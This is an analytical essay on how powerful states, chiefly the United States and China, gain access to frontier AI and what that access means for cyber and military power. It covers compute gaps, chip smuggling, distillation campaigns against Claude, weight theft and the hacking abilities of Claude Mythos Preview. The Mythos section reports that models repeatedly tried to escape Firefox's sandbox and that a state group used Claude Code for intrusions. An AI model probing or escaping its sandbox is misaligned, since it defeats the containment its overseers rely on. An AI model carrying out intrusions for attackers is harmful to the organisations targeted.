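# Powerful states and frontier AI: judging the risks and stating a position on them

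## Background: frontier AI, major states and kinds of access

Many governments, companies and researchers believe that a powerful state with the best AI systems could disrupt international security, tighten control over its own people and skew the rules that govern the technology. Anthropic, the American company that builds the Claude models, holds one version of this belief. In its policy paper *2028* (May 2026), the company expressed concern about the risks from "any powerful authoritarian political systems with access to frontier AI systems". This concern has three conditions: power, authoritarian rule and access to frontier AI.

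Other people worry about every major state, including elected governments, and not only authoritarian ones. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* comes close to this position. The federation wrote that AI risk "does not sit within any single domain or threat actor" and traced it to how capable tools interact with the institutions that use them. Under the broader view, the United States is the obvious state to examine first because its companies have the best models, whereas a claim about authoritarian states excludes it for as long as it stays a democracy, whatever it does with AI.

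Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, including unreleased ones. As of May 2026, by the federation's account, such systems could write and debug software, analyze scientific material and help people plan multi-step operations, though unevenly. A model at the frontier in spring may be ordinary by the following winter. A model's weights are the learned numbers that make it up, and anyone who has them can run the model without the developer. Compute means the chips and computing time used to train and run models. A major state is one with the money, compute, military and institutions to use frontier AI at national scale. The United States and China clearly qualify. Most other countries have only some of these resources.

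### Four grades of access

"Access" is the slipperiest word in the claim. An official who types questions into a chatbot has access, and so does a country that can train the chatbot from nothing. Four grades are worth keeping apart:

1. Ordinary use, on the terms any customer gets. Example: a ministry buys subscriptions to a commercial model and drafts its reports with it.
2. Privileged or exclusive use of a model that is closed to the public. Example: in April 2026 Anthropic released its Claude Mythos Preview model to select partners only.
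3. Possession of the weights. Example: a government downloads Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, and runs it on its own machines.
4. The ability to build an equal system. Example: the United States has this ability through Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

The kinds of access differ mainly in who can take the access away. A developer can watch what a customer does, refuse some requests and close the account, but it can do none of this once others have a copy of the model's weights. Moonshot planned to publish the weights of Kimi K3 in July 2026, making it an "open-weight" model. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) pointed out that governments as well as companies could then customize it and run it on their own systems. Anthropic objects to such releases on the grounds that anyone with the weights can remove the safeguards.

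A state that obtains a model's weights but can't improve on them, though, will fall behind as newer models come out. Only the fourth grade of access lets a state keep its models current. A state also needs chips to run a model, and one with few chips will get much less work out of the same weights than one with many.

The grades also don't form a strict ranking. For a few months, exclusive use of a model with a new ability may be worth more than the weights of an older one. The fourth grade belongs primarily to companies, so the US government can use what American companies build only if it can buy it or persuade or compel them to provide it.

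### How far ahead the United States is

American companies build the strongest models. Epoch AI, a research group, found that American models led its capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks, from 2023 to the end of 2025. Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, and the gap ranged from four to 14 months. No other country is close. China's strength is spread across many companies. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, contrasts three American frontier companies with a changing group of dozens of strong Chinese ones.

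Recent estimates of the US lead over China in AI mostly fall between three and nine months. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's former national security adviser, put it at about six months in October 2026, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026). In November, the writer Dan Wang estimated six to nine months in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*. But in July, after Moonshot and Alibaba released new models, Chow (2026) reported in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* that the lead had seemingly shrunk from months to weeks. In 2022, some experts had put it at three years or more.

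Estimates of the gap differ partly because they use different tests. The Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* reported that DeepSeek placed V4, its spring 2026 model, three to six months behind the best. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing office within the US standards agency NIST, put the gap at about eight months. CAISI used nine benchmarks and described two of them as held out, meaning that developers could not have trained on the questions. Models score misleadingly well on questions they saw in training, which may explain some of the difference. Both parties also have a stake in the result, since DeepSeek sells the model and CAISI belongs to a government that is competing with China.

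The field being tested matters at least as much. Kimi K3 finished ahead of Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, in Arena's text ranking, where users vote for the answer they prefer. Days later, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (NIST, 2026) presented a test of the same model's hacking skills by CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). One of its benchmarks measures whether a model, given a software flaw, can write a complete working attack. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall, against an average of 76.2% for the top American models. Within about a week, there were reports that China had erased the American lead and reports that it was far behind, all based on real results. The hacking result is more relevant to a question about security.

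It is also out of date. In October Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, which passed OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on an index run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis (Franzen, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*).

Then there is the matter of units. Stanford University's AI Index for 2026 found a gap of 2.7% between the top American and Chinese models, which Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) presented as near parity. A small gap in scores can still be a long time. Since September 2024 the top of Epoch AI's index has risen by 14 points a year, Epoch AI found, which gives a rough exchange rate:

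$$\text{lead in months} \approx 12 \times \frac{\text{gap in points}}{14}$$

DeepSeek-V3.2, released on December 1, 2025, scored 144.6. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released two weeks earlier, scored 154.0. The 9.4-point gap is equivalent to eight months. A second method gives the same result, since an earlier Google model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had reached 144.6 at the end of March 2025, eight months before DeepSeek did. However, the estimate is less precise than this agreement suggests, because the confidence interval around DeepSeek's score is about six points wide, which is equivalent to five months.

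The number of months that a given gap in points represents also changes over time. From January to May 2026, the best open-weight models lagged the best closed ones by eight points and by four months, according to Epoch AI's averages. At the old rate, eight points would have been seven months. The most likely explanation is that the frontier was advancing faster, so it took less time to gain eight points. A lead can therefore shrink in months while it stays the same, or even grows, in ability. The Council on Foreign Relations raised a similar possibility when it noted that the real gap might be widening, since American companies now use AI to speed up work on their next models.

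Published estimates are also limited because outsiders mostly test released models. If a company keeps its best system to itself or shares it with only a few partners, outsiders cannot measure its lead.

*"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) raises a different objection to measuring the gap in months. It divides Chinese capability into a homegrown part, from domestic chips, talent and data, and a part derived from the United States through smuggled chips, espionage and distillation (training one model on another's outputs). If the second part is large, the gap in months is a poor measure of what China could do alone. Better security would also reduce the derived part, but not the homegrown part.

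Four to nine months is a reasonable range for general ability in December 2026, but applying it to any particular military or intelligence task requires testing ability on that task.

### The gap in compute

The difference in chips is larger and somewhat easier to see. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026), Cottier and Bye of Epoch AI compared one of China's largest AI data centers, Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, with the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. They counted and measured the cooling units on each building in satellite photographs, then worked out how much heat the units could remove and therefore how much power the computers inside could draw. They inferred which chips fill the buildings from Huawei's estimated chip sales, allowing four months for delivery and installation.

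The result was about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. A 910C has roughly three quarters of the computing power of an H100, the Nvidia chip commonly used for comparison. Horinger therefore has the equivalent of about 81,000 H100s, with a 90% confidence interval from 36,000 to 141,000. Colossus 2, in the United States, has about 14 times as much computing power, and would still have eight times as much if Horinger were at the top of that interval.

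Horinger is growing, but slowly by the standards of the field. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that it will reach 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028. According to Epoch AI, the record for the largest AI data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024. At that pace, the record would more than quadruple over the same period.

The gap in compute between the United States and China looks smaller nationally than it does between the two buildings. Wang put American compute at roughly seven times China's, and Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, put it at about nine times. Export controls, the legal limits on selling advanced chips to China, account for some of the gap, and so does spending. According to Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft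 spent about $80 billion on AI facilities and equipment in 2025 alone.

Parrack thinks that America's real advantage is compute and that its few months' lead in research matters less. More chips allow more experiments and let more copies of a finished model work at once. The argument is good but incomplete, and it fits the four grades of access because two states with equally good models are still unequal if one can run nine times as many copies. Parrack also warns that China can close much of the American lead overnight if it can steal the weights or distill the models. This caveat applies to any estimate of the lead in months.

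### Other states

Britain, France, the Gulf states and Russia each have some of what makes a state a major one in AI. Britain is home to much of Google DeepMind, which Epoch AI lists under both Britain and the United States. Britain's AISI is also one of the few government bodies able to test frontier models. France has Mistral, the best-known European developer. Mistral Medium 3, released in May 2025, scored about 12 points lower on Epoch AI's index than OpenAI's o3, released a month earlier.

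The Gulf states have capital and cheap energy, but they buy American chips for their large data centers, so they depend on Washington's permission. They train few models themselves. MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026), a bank's digest of Stanford and Epoch AI data, lists 74 models for the Middle East and North Africa, compared with 1,618 for the United States and 849 for China. Russian developers such as Sberbank and Yandex are well behind the frontier, and sanctions restrict the country's supply of advanced chips. Russia matters here chiefly because it has a nuclear arsenal and can download any model weights that are publicly released.

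### Where the worry comes from

Arguments about AI and state power use three terms from the study of strategy. In a security dilemma, the steps one state takes for its own safety make others less safe, so they respond in kind. Second-strike capability is the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a first strike. A decisive strategic advantage is superiority great enough for one actor to impose its will on all others and keep doing so.

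The philosopher Nick Bostrom brought the last of these to a wide audience in *Superintelligence* (2014). He asked whether the first project to build a machine far cleverer than people could gain such an advantage, and argued that it depended on how quickly the machine went from human level to far beyond it. If this took days, a small lead over the runner-up might be enough, but if it took years, several projects would probably advance side by side. Ten years later, two essays applied this question to the United States and China. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (June 2024) that superintelligence would be militarily decisive and that American labs were failing to protect their secrets. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024) that a coalition of democracies should secure a lead and slow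 its adversaries' access to chips. The debate gained a concrete case in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, which could find software flaws and chain them into attacks on its own. In its May paper, Anthropic asks readers to imagine that a Chinese lab had built it first.

Whether that prospect justifies the concern depends on several judgments, which should be made in order. The first is what access a state has now and what access it could gain. The second is what effects that access would have abroad, on the military balance, rivals' conduct and shared safety rules, and at home, on the state's own people. Those estimates are needed to decide whether the concern is about every powerful state or one of them, and to choose measures that address it. A company should write its public position last, when it knows how much of that position the evidence supports.

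## Establish what access a state has and how it could gain more

The simplest way to map a state's access is to go through the routes by which it could get some. There are seven: building models at home, buying or renting compute abroad, smuggling chips, distillation, stealing weights, downloading open-weight models, and ordering domestic companies to serve the state. Three questions apply to each route:

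1. Which of the four grades of access does it yield, and to how good a model?
2. How long would it take from the day the state decided to use it?
3. Who could notice it, and who could stop it?

Some routes don't provide a model. A government that smuggles in chips gains nothing until someone trains or runs a model on them. Chips and distillation improve what a country's own developers can build, so their value depends on how good those developers already are.

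### Building at home, and the chips it takes

China already has the fourth grade of access, the ability to build, though its models are some months behind the best American ones. In *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, Chhabra (2025) told a Senate subcommittee in December 2025, on behalf of Anthropic, that China meaningfully lagged only in compute, because it could not make enough advanced chips. China had the advantage in electricity, having added more than 400 gigawatts of net generating capacity in 2024, over ten times what the United States added, and it produced far more science and engineering graduates.

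Anthropic later cited an analysis estimating that Huawei would produce 4% as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% as much in 2027. The 2026 figure implies a 25-fold gap between the companies, but the estimates of the national gap in compute are only seven- to ninefold. The comparison is imperfect because the first gap is in a year's output, the second is in installed stock, and China has other chipmakers. Still, the difference is large enough to suggest that Chinese developers rely heavily on foreign chips.

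Many of these chips never enter China. *China's tech giants take AI model training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* (Irish Times, 2025) reported, citing two people with direct knowledge, that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their latest models in Southeast Asian data centers. The practice had grown steadily since April 2025, when Washington moved to restrict sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia made for the Chinese market. Typically, a Chinese company leases space in a data center that a non-Chinese company owns and runs. This was legal because US export law covers the sale of chips but not their remote use, and the Trump administration had scrapped a Biden-era rule that would have closed that gap.

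A year later, *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026) cited a New York Times report that a firm called Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips in the Malaysian state of Johor on Alibaba's behalf. *Why is the US targeting Southeast Asia* (CNA, 2026) reports that the US government moved that same month to close the loophole by tightening chip restrictions on four Southeast Asian countries.

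Renting compute abroad is comparatively visible, since every data center has an owner and a host government, and Washington can put pressure on both. It is also poorly suited to secret work. The Irish Times noted that Chinese companies are not allowed to move private data out of the country, so they have to do any training on a local client's data at home. A military client would presumably be stricter. Offshore compute therefore helps the Chinese state mainly by improving general models that it can then adapt at home.

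Smugglers bring the chips themselves into China. In the largest known case, federal prosecutors charged a co-founder of the American server maker Super Micro and two other men in March 2026. The US Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* alleges that a Southeast Asian company ordered servers as if for itself, had them repacked in unmarked boxes and sent them on to China. The company bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. That is the value of its purchases, though news reports often give it as the amount diverted. The firmest figure for servers that reached China is at least $510 million worth in a few weeks of April and May 2025.

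If the charges are true, a single smuggling ring could supply enough compute to matter on a national scale. At an assumed $40,000 per chip, server included, $2.5 billion buys about 62,000 chips, and the $510 million alone would buy about 13,000. If all 62,000 were H100s and all arrived, they would have about three quarters of the computing power that Epoch AI found at Huawei's Horinger site.

The case also shows how slowly the authorities can catch up. According to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026), the scheme began around October 2023, almost two and a half years before the charges. Prosecutors say the men set out thousands of dummy servers to fool the manufacturer's auditors and later used some of them for a Commerce Department inspection. One of the three, the contractor Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty in October 2026. Constantin's *Super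 Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (2026) reports that the co-founder denies the charges. The US Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle* announced a second prosecution, which concerns chips worth millions of dollars, not billions, and a route through Thailand.

DeepSeek, by contrast, trained its models inside China, according to the Irish paper, using a large number of Nvidia chips it had stockpiled before the export bans. The paper also reports that Huawei engineers worked at DeepSeek's headquarters. Anthropic cites US government and media reports that DeepSeek trained its latest model on chips that American firms are barred from selling to China. Both accounts can be true, because a chip that was legal to buy in 2022 may be illegal to buy now.

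### Distillation

A developer can train a weaker model on a stronger model's answers, and can also have the stronger model write practice tasks or grade the weaker model's work. Developers routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. The dispute is about doing it with a competitor's model against the competitor's terms.

In February, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of distilling Claude on an industrial scale in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). It counted over 150,000 exchanges by DeepSeek, 3.4 million by Moonshot and 13 million by MiniMax, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts in all. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the companies used services that resell access. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

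Anthropic later reported a larger campaign. In a June letter that Reuters saw, it said operators affiliated with Alibaba had held more than 28.8 million exchanges with Claude through almost 25,000 accounts between April 22 and June 5. That is about 640,000 exchanges a day, and the total is more than Anthropic had attributed to the other three companies together. Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment.

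Others have made similar charges. In September the US cyber defense agency accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and other Chinese developers of systematic distillation (Deccan Chronicle, *China Says US Accusations of AI Theft Are 'Groundless'*, 2026). At the end of that month OpenAI accused Moonshot of distilling its models on a wide scale (Ruberry, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*, 2026).

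Only the developer of the stronger model is well placed to notice distillation, since each prompt looks harmless and the pattern shows up only across thousands of accounts. Almost no one else can stop it, either. Osmonbekov (2026) pointed out that export controls did not cover unauthorized distillation at scale as of June 2026. By then Anthropic was shutting millions of accounts a week that facilitated distillation, Chhabra said in July. It had also released Claude Fable 5 in June with filters that pass suspect requests to a weaker model. *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 curbs to create new hurdles* (Shen, 2026) quotes Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, who thought Chinese developers "might find it nearly impossible" to use the model to speed up their own work. But researchers around the world objected to the restrictions, and Anthropic withdrew part of its enforcement plan. Such filters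 also hinder legitimate research.

### How much of China's progress distillation explains

*US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) reports an estimate by Anthropic's Chhabra that the American lead over China was six to nine months and could have been twice as long, at 12 to 18 months, without distillation.

The Chinese government rejects the charge. The Commerce Ministry first denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models and called the practice widespread in both countries, according to *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*, from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University. In September the ministry called distillation a neutral technique that American companies also use, accused Washington of a double standard and threatened countermeasures, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims,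 vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times. Beijing also accuses American companies of training on Chinese models, as Deccan Chronicle reported in *Beijing Accuses US AI Firms of Training Models on Chinese Examples* (2026).

The charge of a double standard has some merit. Hsiao (2026), in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, found prominent American developers building products on Chinese open models. But a company that publishes its weights invites others to build on them, whereas Anthropic forbids what it says the Chinese companies did. The ministry's better point is that distillation is an ordinary technique, and several AI researchers added that nobody holds copyright in a model's output. Both points concern whether distillation is theft, not how much it helped the Chinese companies.

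After White House officials said that Kimi K3 had drawn on Claude Fable 5, Moonshot employee Randy Xian replied that Fable had gone public on July 1 and K3 on July 15, and joked that Moonshot must have trained a frontier model in 15 days. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports the exchange. It also quotes researchers who complained that the officials had given no evidence and pointed to K3's technical innovations. Xian's reply is a good answer to the narrow claim about Fable, although Fable had first come out in early June, which makes the window about five weeks. It doesn't answer the broader claim that Moonshot has drawn on Claude models, because Anthropic had reported in February that Moonshot used earlier ones.

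Anthropic's evidence is strongest on who was behind the accounts. The company matched technical data from Moonshot's campaign to the public profiles of senior staff, and traced DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers. This evidence does not measure the answers' effect on the models. The volumes look small beside a full training run. If an exchange averaged 2,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), Moonshot's 3.4 million exchanges would come to about seven billion tokens, while a large model typically reads ten trillion or more in its first stage of training. But volume is a crude guide, because distilled answers are used in the later stages, when developers teach a model to reason and use tools. A small amount of good material can make a large difference in those stages.

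Fable 5's filters provide a rough test of whether Claude's answers were the main source of Chinese progress. If they were, Chinese developers should have started to lose ground after June, but they did not. Kimi K3 came out in mid-July. By late September, Ruberry reports, Anthropic was warning that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, rivaled Claude Mythos in hacking ability. Anthropic had first released Mythos to its partners less than six months earlier. In October, Kimi K3.1 Pro passed GPT-6 Astra on one index. The test is imperfect because Moonshot and Z.ai could have trained on Claude's answers from the spring or on answers from other companies' models.

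The Chinese side seems to have the stronger argument about what matters most, even on its accusers' figures. Chhabra's estimate implies that without distillation, Chinese companies would still reach each new level of ability 12 to 18 months after American ones. Only skilled researchers with a lot of compute could do that, and Anthropic credits Chinese labs with "world-class talent". Distillation probably saves China some months, but the estimate of six to nine comes from a company that competes with the accused and was asking for new laws against them, so it is better treated as an upper figure.

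### Stealing or downloading the weights

Stealing a leading American model's weights would give China the third grade of access at the frontier itself. None of the distillation campaigns involved stolen weights.

The usual standard for judging this risk is the set of five security levels for model weights that RAND, an American research organization, published in 2024. A developer at level one can keep out amateurs, and one at level three can withstand criminal gangs and disloyal insiders. Level four is meant to withstand the routine operations of the most capable states, and level five their top-priority operations. Only these last two levels are relevant to major states, so a company can have good security by ordinary commercial standards and still be vulnerable to theft by one of them. Anyone judging a company's claim to be secure should ask which level it meets and who outside the company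 has checked.

A state can get the same grade of access within hours by downloading open weights, and no one can stop it once the weights are published. This is by far the best route for a state without developers of its own. It adds less for China, whose companies publish most of the strongest open models, and for the United States, which has better closed ones. The route may also become less useful, since Anthropic observes that Chinese labs seem to be moving toward keeping their best models to themselves.

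### Ordering domestic companies to serve the state

A government can demand more from a domestic company than it could take from a foreign one. It can demand priority service, a copy of the weights, or the work of the engineers who will build the next model. The last of these is the fourth grade of access. None of these demands requires new chips or a new training run, so how long they take depends mostly on officials and lawyers. An order could also cover unreleased models.

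The Chinese government faces few legal or political obstacles to gaining access. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organizations to assist state intelligence work, and Chhabra told the Senate that China's policy of military-civil fusion channels commercial models into military and intelligence use. Anthropic says the Chinese military already buys DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles and to support cyber operations. These purchases are better evidence of demand than of compulsion, though, because anybody can download DeepSeek's open models.

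The American government has strong powers too. The Defense Production Act lets the president put government contracts ahead of other customers' orders. A brief export control on AI models in June 2026 led to a temporary shutdown by Anthropic, according to *Китайці стверджують, що не крали іноземні ШІ технології* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian article that draws on Bloomberg's reporting. But it is harder for the government to make a company help than to make it stop, and American companies can refuse terms and go to court, as Anthropic did in its dispute with the Pentagon.

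The table applies the three questions to both countries as of late 2026. The speeds are rough judgments.

| Route | China | United States | Who could notice or stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building at home | Grade 4 now, four to nine months behind the frontier | Grade 4 now, at the frontier | Suppliers of chips and chipmaking tools; both countries depend on chips from Taiwan |
| Buying or renting compute abroad | Improves home-built models within months | Useful for expansion, not needed for access | Data center owners, host governments, Washington |
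| Smuggling chips | Improves home-built models within months | No need | Manufacturers, customs officers and prosecutors, often years late |
| Distillation | Improves home-built models within weeks or months | Possible, but with less to gain from weaker models | The developer of the stronger model |
| Stealing weights | Grade 3 at the frontier if it succeeds; timing unpredictable | Grade 3, but of weaker models, many of them free | The developer's security staff, intelligence agencies |
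| Downloading open weights | Grade 3 within hours, months behind the frontier | Grade 3 within hours, including Chinese models | Nobody, after publication |
| Ordering domestic companies | Up to grade 4 within weeks, four to nine months behind the frontier | Up to grade 4 within weeks, at the frontier, if the order survives in court | In China, few people outside the state; in the United States, the companies, courts, Congress and the press |

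The quickest way for either government to reach the fourth grade is to use its power over its own companies. China's companies took years to learn to build their models, but Beijing could direct them to work for the state within weeks. It would then have the best Chinese model, though not the best in the world, and the people who can improve it. Washington would get the world's best model but would face more resistance. Export controls and account bans can make the Chinese companies' models worse than they would otherwise be, but they don't weaken Beijing's control over those companies.

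## Estimate how far access would shift military power

A government that obtains a frontier model still has to turn it into something its forces can use. Most claims about AI and military power concern cyber operations, intelligence analysis, autonomous forces such as drone swarms, or weapons research. These uses differ mainly in how much work remains once the model is ready.

| Use | What a better model adds | What else it takes | Rough time to field |
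|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber operations | Finds software flaws and writes attacks that use them | Skilled operators, a way into the target network, knowledge of what to disrupt | Weeks to months |
| Intelligence analysis | Reads, translates and connects far more material | Satellites, intercepts and agents to collect it; secure computers; analysts to check the results | Months |
| Autonomous forces | Better navigation, targeting and coordination | Factories, chips that fit in a vehicle, field trials, trained units, doctrine | One to several years |
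| Weapons research | Faster design and simulation | Laboratories, materials, test ranges, production lines | Several years to decades |

The times are rough judgments, but their order is fairly reliable. A model can produce a cyber weapon directly because the weapon is software, whereas a drone swarm has to be built in a factory.

In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon discusses why the slower uses are slow. Even if an AI had brilliant ideas for making drone swarms work, people would still have to set up factories and production processes and make thousands of small decisions to build the swarms and fit them into a working military. Those people have different goals, and each knows things that others don't. Fearon doubts that any amount of machine intelligence would remove this problem.

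The Pentagon's Replicator program had trouble of this kind with fairly simple machines. It set out in August 2023 to field thousands of autonomous drones within two years but had reportedly delivered only hundreds by the deadline.

Anthropic expects much less delay. It wrote that when a model reaches a new level in autonomous targeting, finding software flaws or coordinating swarms, the government that controls it can deploy the ability "in weeks, not years". That is plausible for finding software flaws, and perhaps for updating the software on drones an army already owns, but not for drones that haven't been built.

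Militaries that adopt a technology early can still win battles with it. Fearon's examples are Azerbaijan, which used drones to help conquer Nagorno-Karabakh, and Ukraine, which used them to hold off Russian advances. AI will very probably give some states this ordinary kind of advantage. Its size is harder to estimate, and the best evidence so far comes from cyber operations.

### What Mythos Preview could do

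On April 7, 2026, the day Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, its researchers Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reported in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* that the model could find and exploit zero-days, or previously unknown flaws, in every major operating system and web browser. They had not trained it specifically for this. The ability came with general improvements in coding and reasoning.

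Their clearest comparison used Firefox. An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had found flaws in the part of Firefox 147 that runs code from web pages. When the researchers tested whether it could turn those flaws into working attacks, it succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. In the same test, Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times and got most of the way there another 29 times. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, had already fixed the flaws in the next version.

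Mozilla also used Mythos Preview to look for new flaws. According to Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*, Firefox 150 fixed 271 flaws the model had found. Mozilla rated 180 of them high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low. It fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, compared with 20 to 30 a month in 2025. Mozilla's breakdown implies that Mythos Preview found roughly 310 of the 423.

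However, an attacker usually can't take over a computer with just one of these 271 flaws. Firefox runs each site's code in a sandbox, a sealed-off process with few powers, so the attacker usually has to chain several flaws together. Mozilla doesn't normally check whether a flaw would work in a real attack. Its logs also recorded models repeatedly trying to escape the sandbox by a route that an earlier design change had closed. Mozilla partly credits the finds to its own improved tools for directing the models, with which even Opus 4.6 had found many serious flaws. Still, in one of Anthropic's tests, Mythos Preview chained four flaws to break out of both a browser's sandbox and the operating system's.

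For a state, the price may matter most. Carlini and colleagues ran Mythos Preview about a thousand times on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for less than $20,000. The runs produced several dozen findings, including a 27-year-old flaw that let an attacker crash any OpenBSD machine that answered over the network. Searching 10,000 programs as thoroughly would cost about $200 million, which a major state's intelligence services could easily afford.

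In independent tests described in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Britain's AI Security Institute found that the model completed 73% of expert-level tasks. No model could complete any of these tasks before April 2025. Mythos Preview was also the first to finish a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The institute thinks the attack would take a person about 20 hours. The Decoder reports that a later version of the model succeeded in six of ten. A military would most want to know whether the model could succeed against a well-defended system, but the institute couldn't say, because the simulated network had no active defenders and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms.

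Some practitioners described a smaller change. One told Insurance Journal (*Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated*, 2026) that Mythos could find more flaws than earlier models with less detailed instructions, which lowers the barrier to entry. This would help a criminal gang more than a major state, which already employs experts and keeps a stock of secret software flaws. A state would gain mainly in volume and speed.

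### What a state with sole first access could have done

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, more than 99% of the flaws the model had found were still unfixed. A state that had the model to itself could have kept all of them secret. It could have searched the software used by rivals' power companies, telephone networks and arms makers, written attacks, and broken in before anyone knew what to look for. It could then have installed backdoors to use in a crisis. Anthropic says China could have used such a model "to further penetrate critical American infrastructure".

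The military value of undisclosed software flaws depends on how long they stay open. A flaw closes only after someone else finds it, the maker writes a fix, and users install it. According to Just Security, the last step alone has typically taken weeks to months. Many power plants and water systems go years without updates because their operators fear setting off wider failures, according to the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks, quoted in Goldstein's *Six Reasons Claude Mythos Is an Inflection Point for AI*.

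Sole access to the model itself wouldn't last long. In April, Goldstein repeated a report that OpenAI was about six months behind. Britain's AI Security Institute reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made a similar jump in hacking ability that spring. Chinese developers took longer. The institute's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that Moonshot's October model matched a June model from Anthropic on three new simulated networks. In July, the institute had estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind on such tasks. But hidden access to a rival's network can last much longer than the lead that made it possible.

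A government with first access must also choose between reporting the flaws it finds and keeping them for attacks. Rival states use much of the same software, so reporting a flaw in Linux protects them too, but keeping it secret leaves the government's own systems exposed. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* imagines a Chinese company giving ministries and the national grid operator exclusive access to such a model to check for vulnerabilities. Anthropic did something similar in the United States. The launch partners it named, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, were all American organizations tasked with fixing important software (Anthropic, 2026). Carlini and colleagues expect such models to help defenders more in the long run, but acknowledge that attackers could benefit first.

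### Military uses so far

The United States has come closest to the kind of first access that Anthropic worries about China having. Two weeks after the announcement, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the National Security Agency (NSA), which conducts electronic espionage, was using Mythos Preview. CISA, the civilian agency that helps protect American infrastructure, didn't have it. In June the Financial Times reported that the NSA was using the model for offensive cyber operations, with about six Anthropic engineers working inside the agency, according to Tom's Hardware's *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims*. Curry's *Anthropic’s Mythos AI Reportedly Enters NSA Offensive Cyber Planning* (2026) adds that the engineers were helping the agency build custom applications. The Pentagon, which oversees the NSA, was calling Anthropic a supply-chain risk at the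 time.

US Cyber Command, the military's hacking force, received its first dedicated AI funding in 2026. Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026) reports that the command is testing commercial models for attack, defense and sorting large volumes of intelligence. It is also building systems that let operators switch models as better ones appear, including models from outside the United States. These systems shorten the time between a new model's release and its use.

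The clearest Chinese example of AI in an operation predates Mythos. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude Code tool against about 30 organizations and had broken into a few of them, with the AI doing 80 to 90% of the work. The group had only customer access, the lowest grade. Anthropic also says the Chinese military buys DeepSeek models. OODA Loop reports a claim by the Chinese security company 360 that its AI had found more than 3,400 software flaws, over 100 of which Chinese authorities had validated.

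Much of the evidence on American use comes from anonymous officials and insiders, and much of the evidence on Chinese use comes from an American competitor. The evidence establishes that both states use frontier or near-frontier models for military and intelligence work, but not how much they have gained. No public evidence shows that the NSA's early access to Mythos Preview gave Washington a large military advantage over Beijing.

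### The case for a decisive advantage

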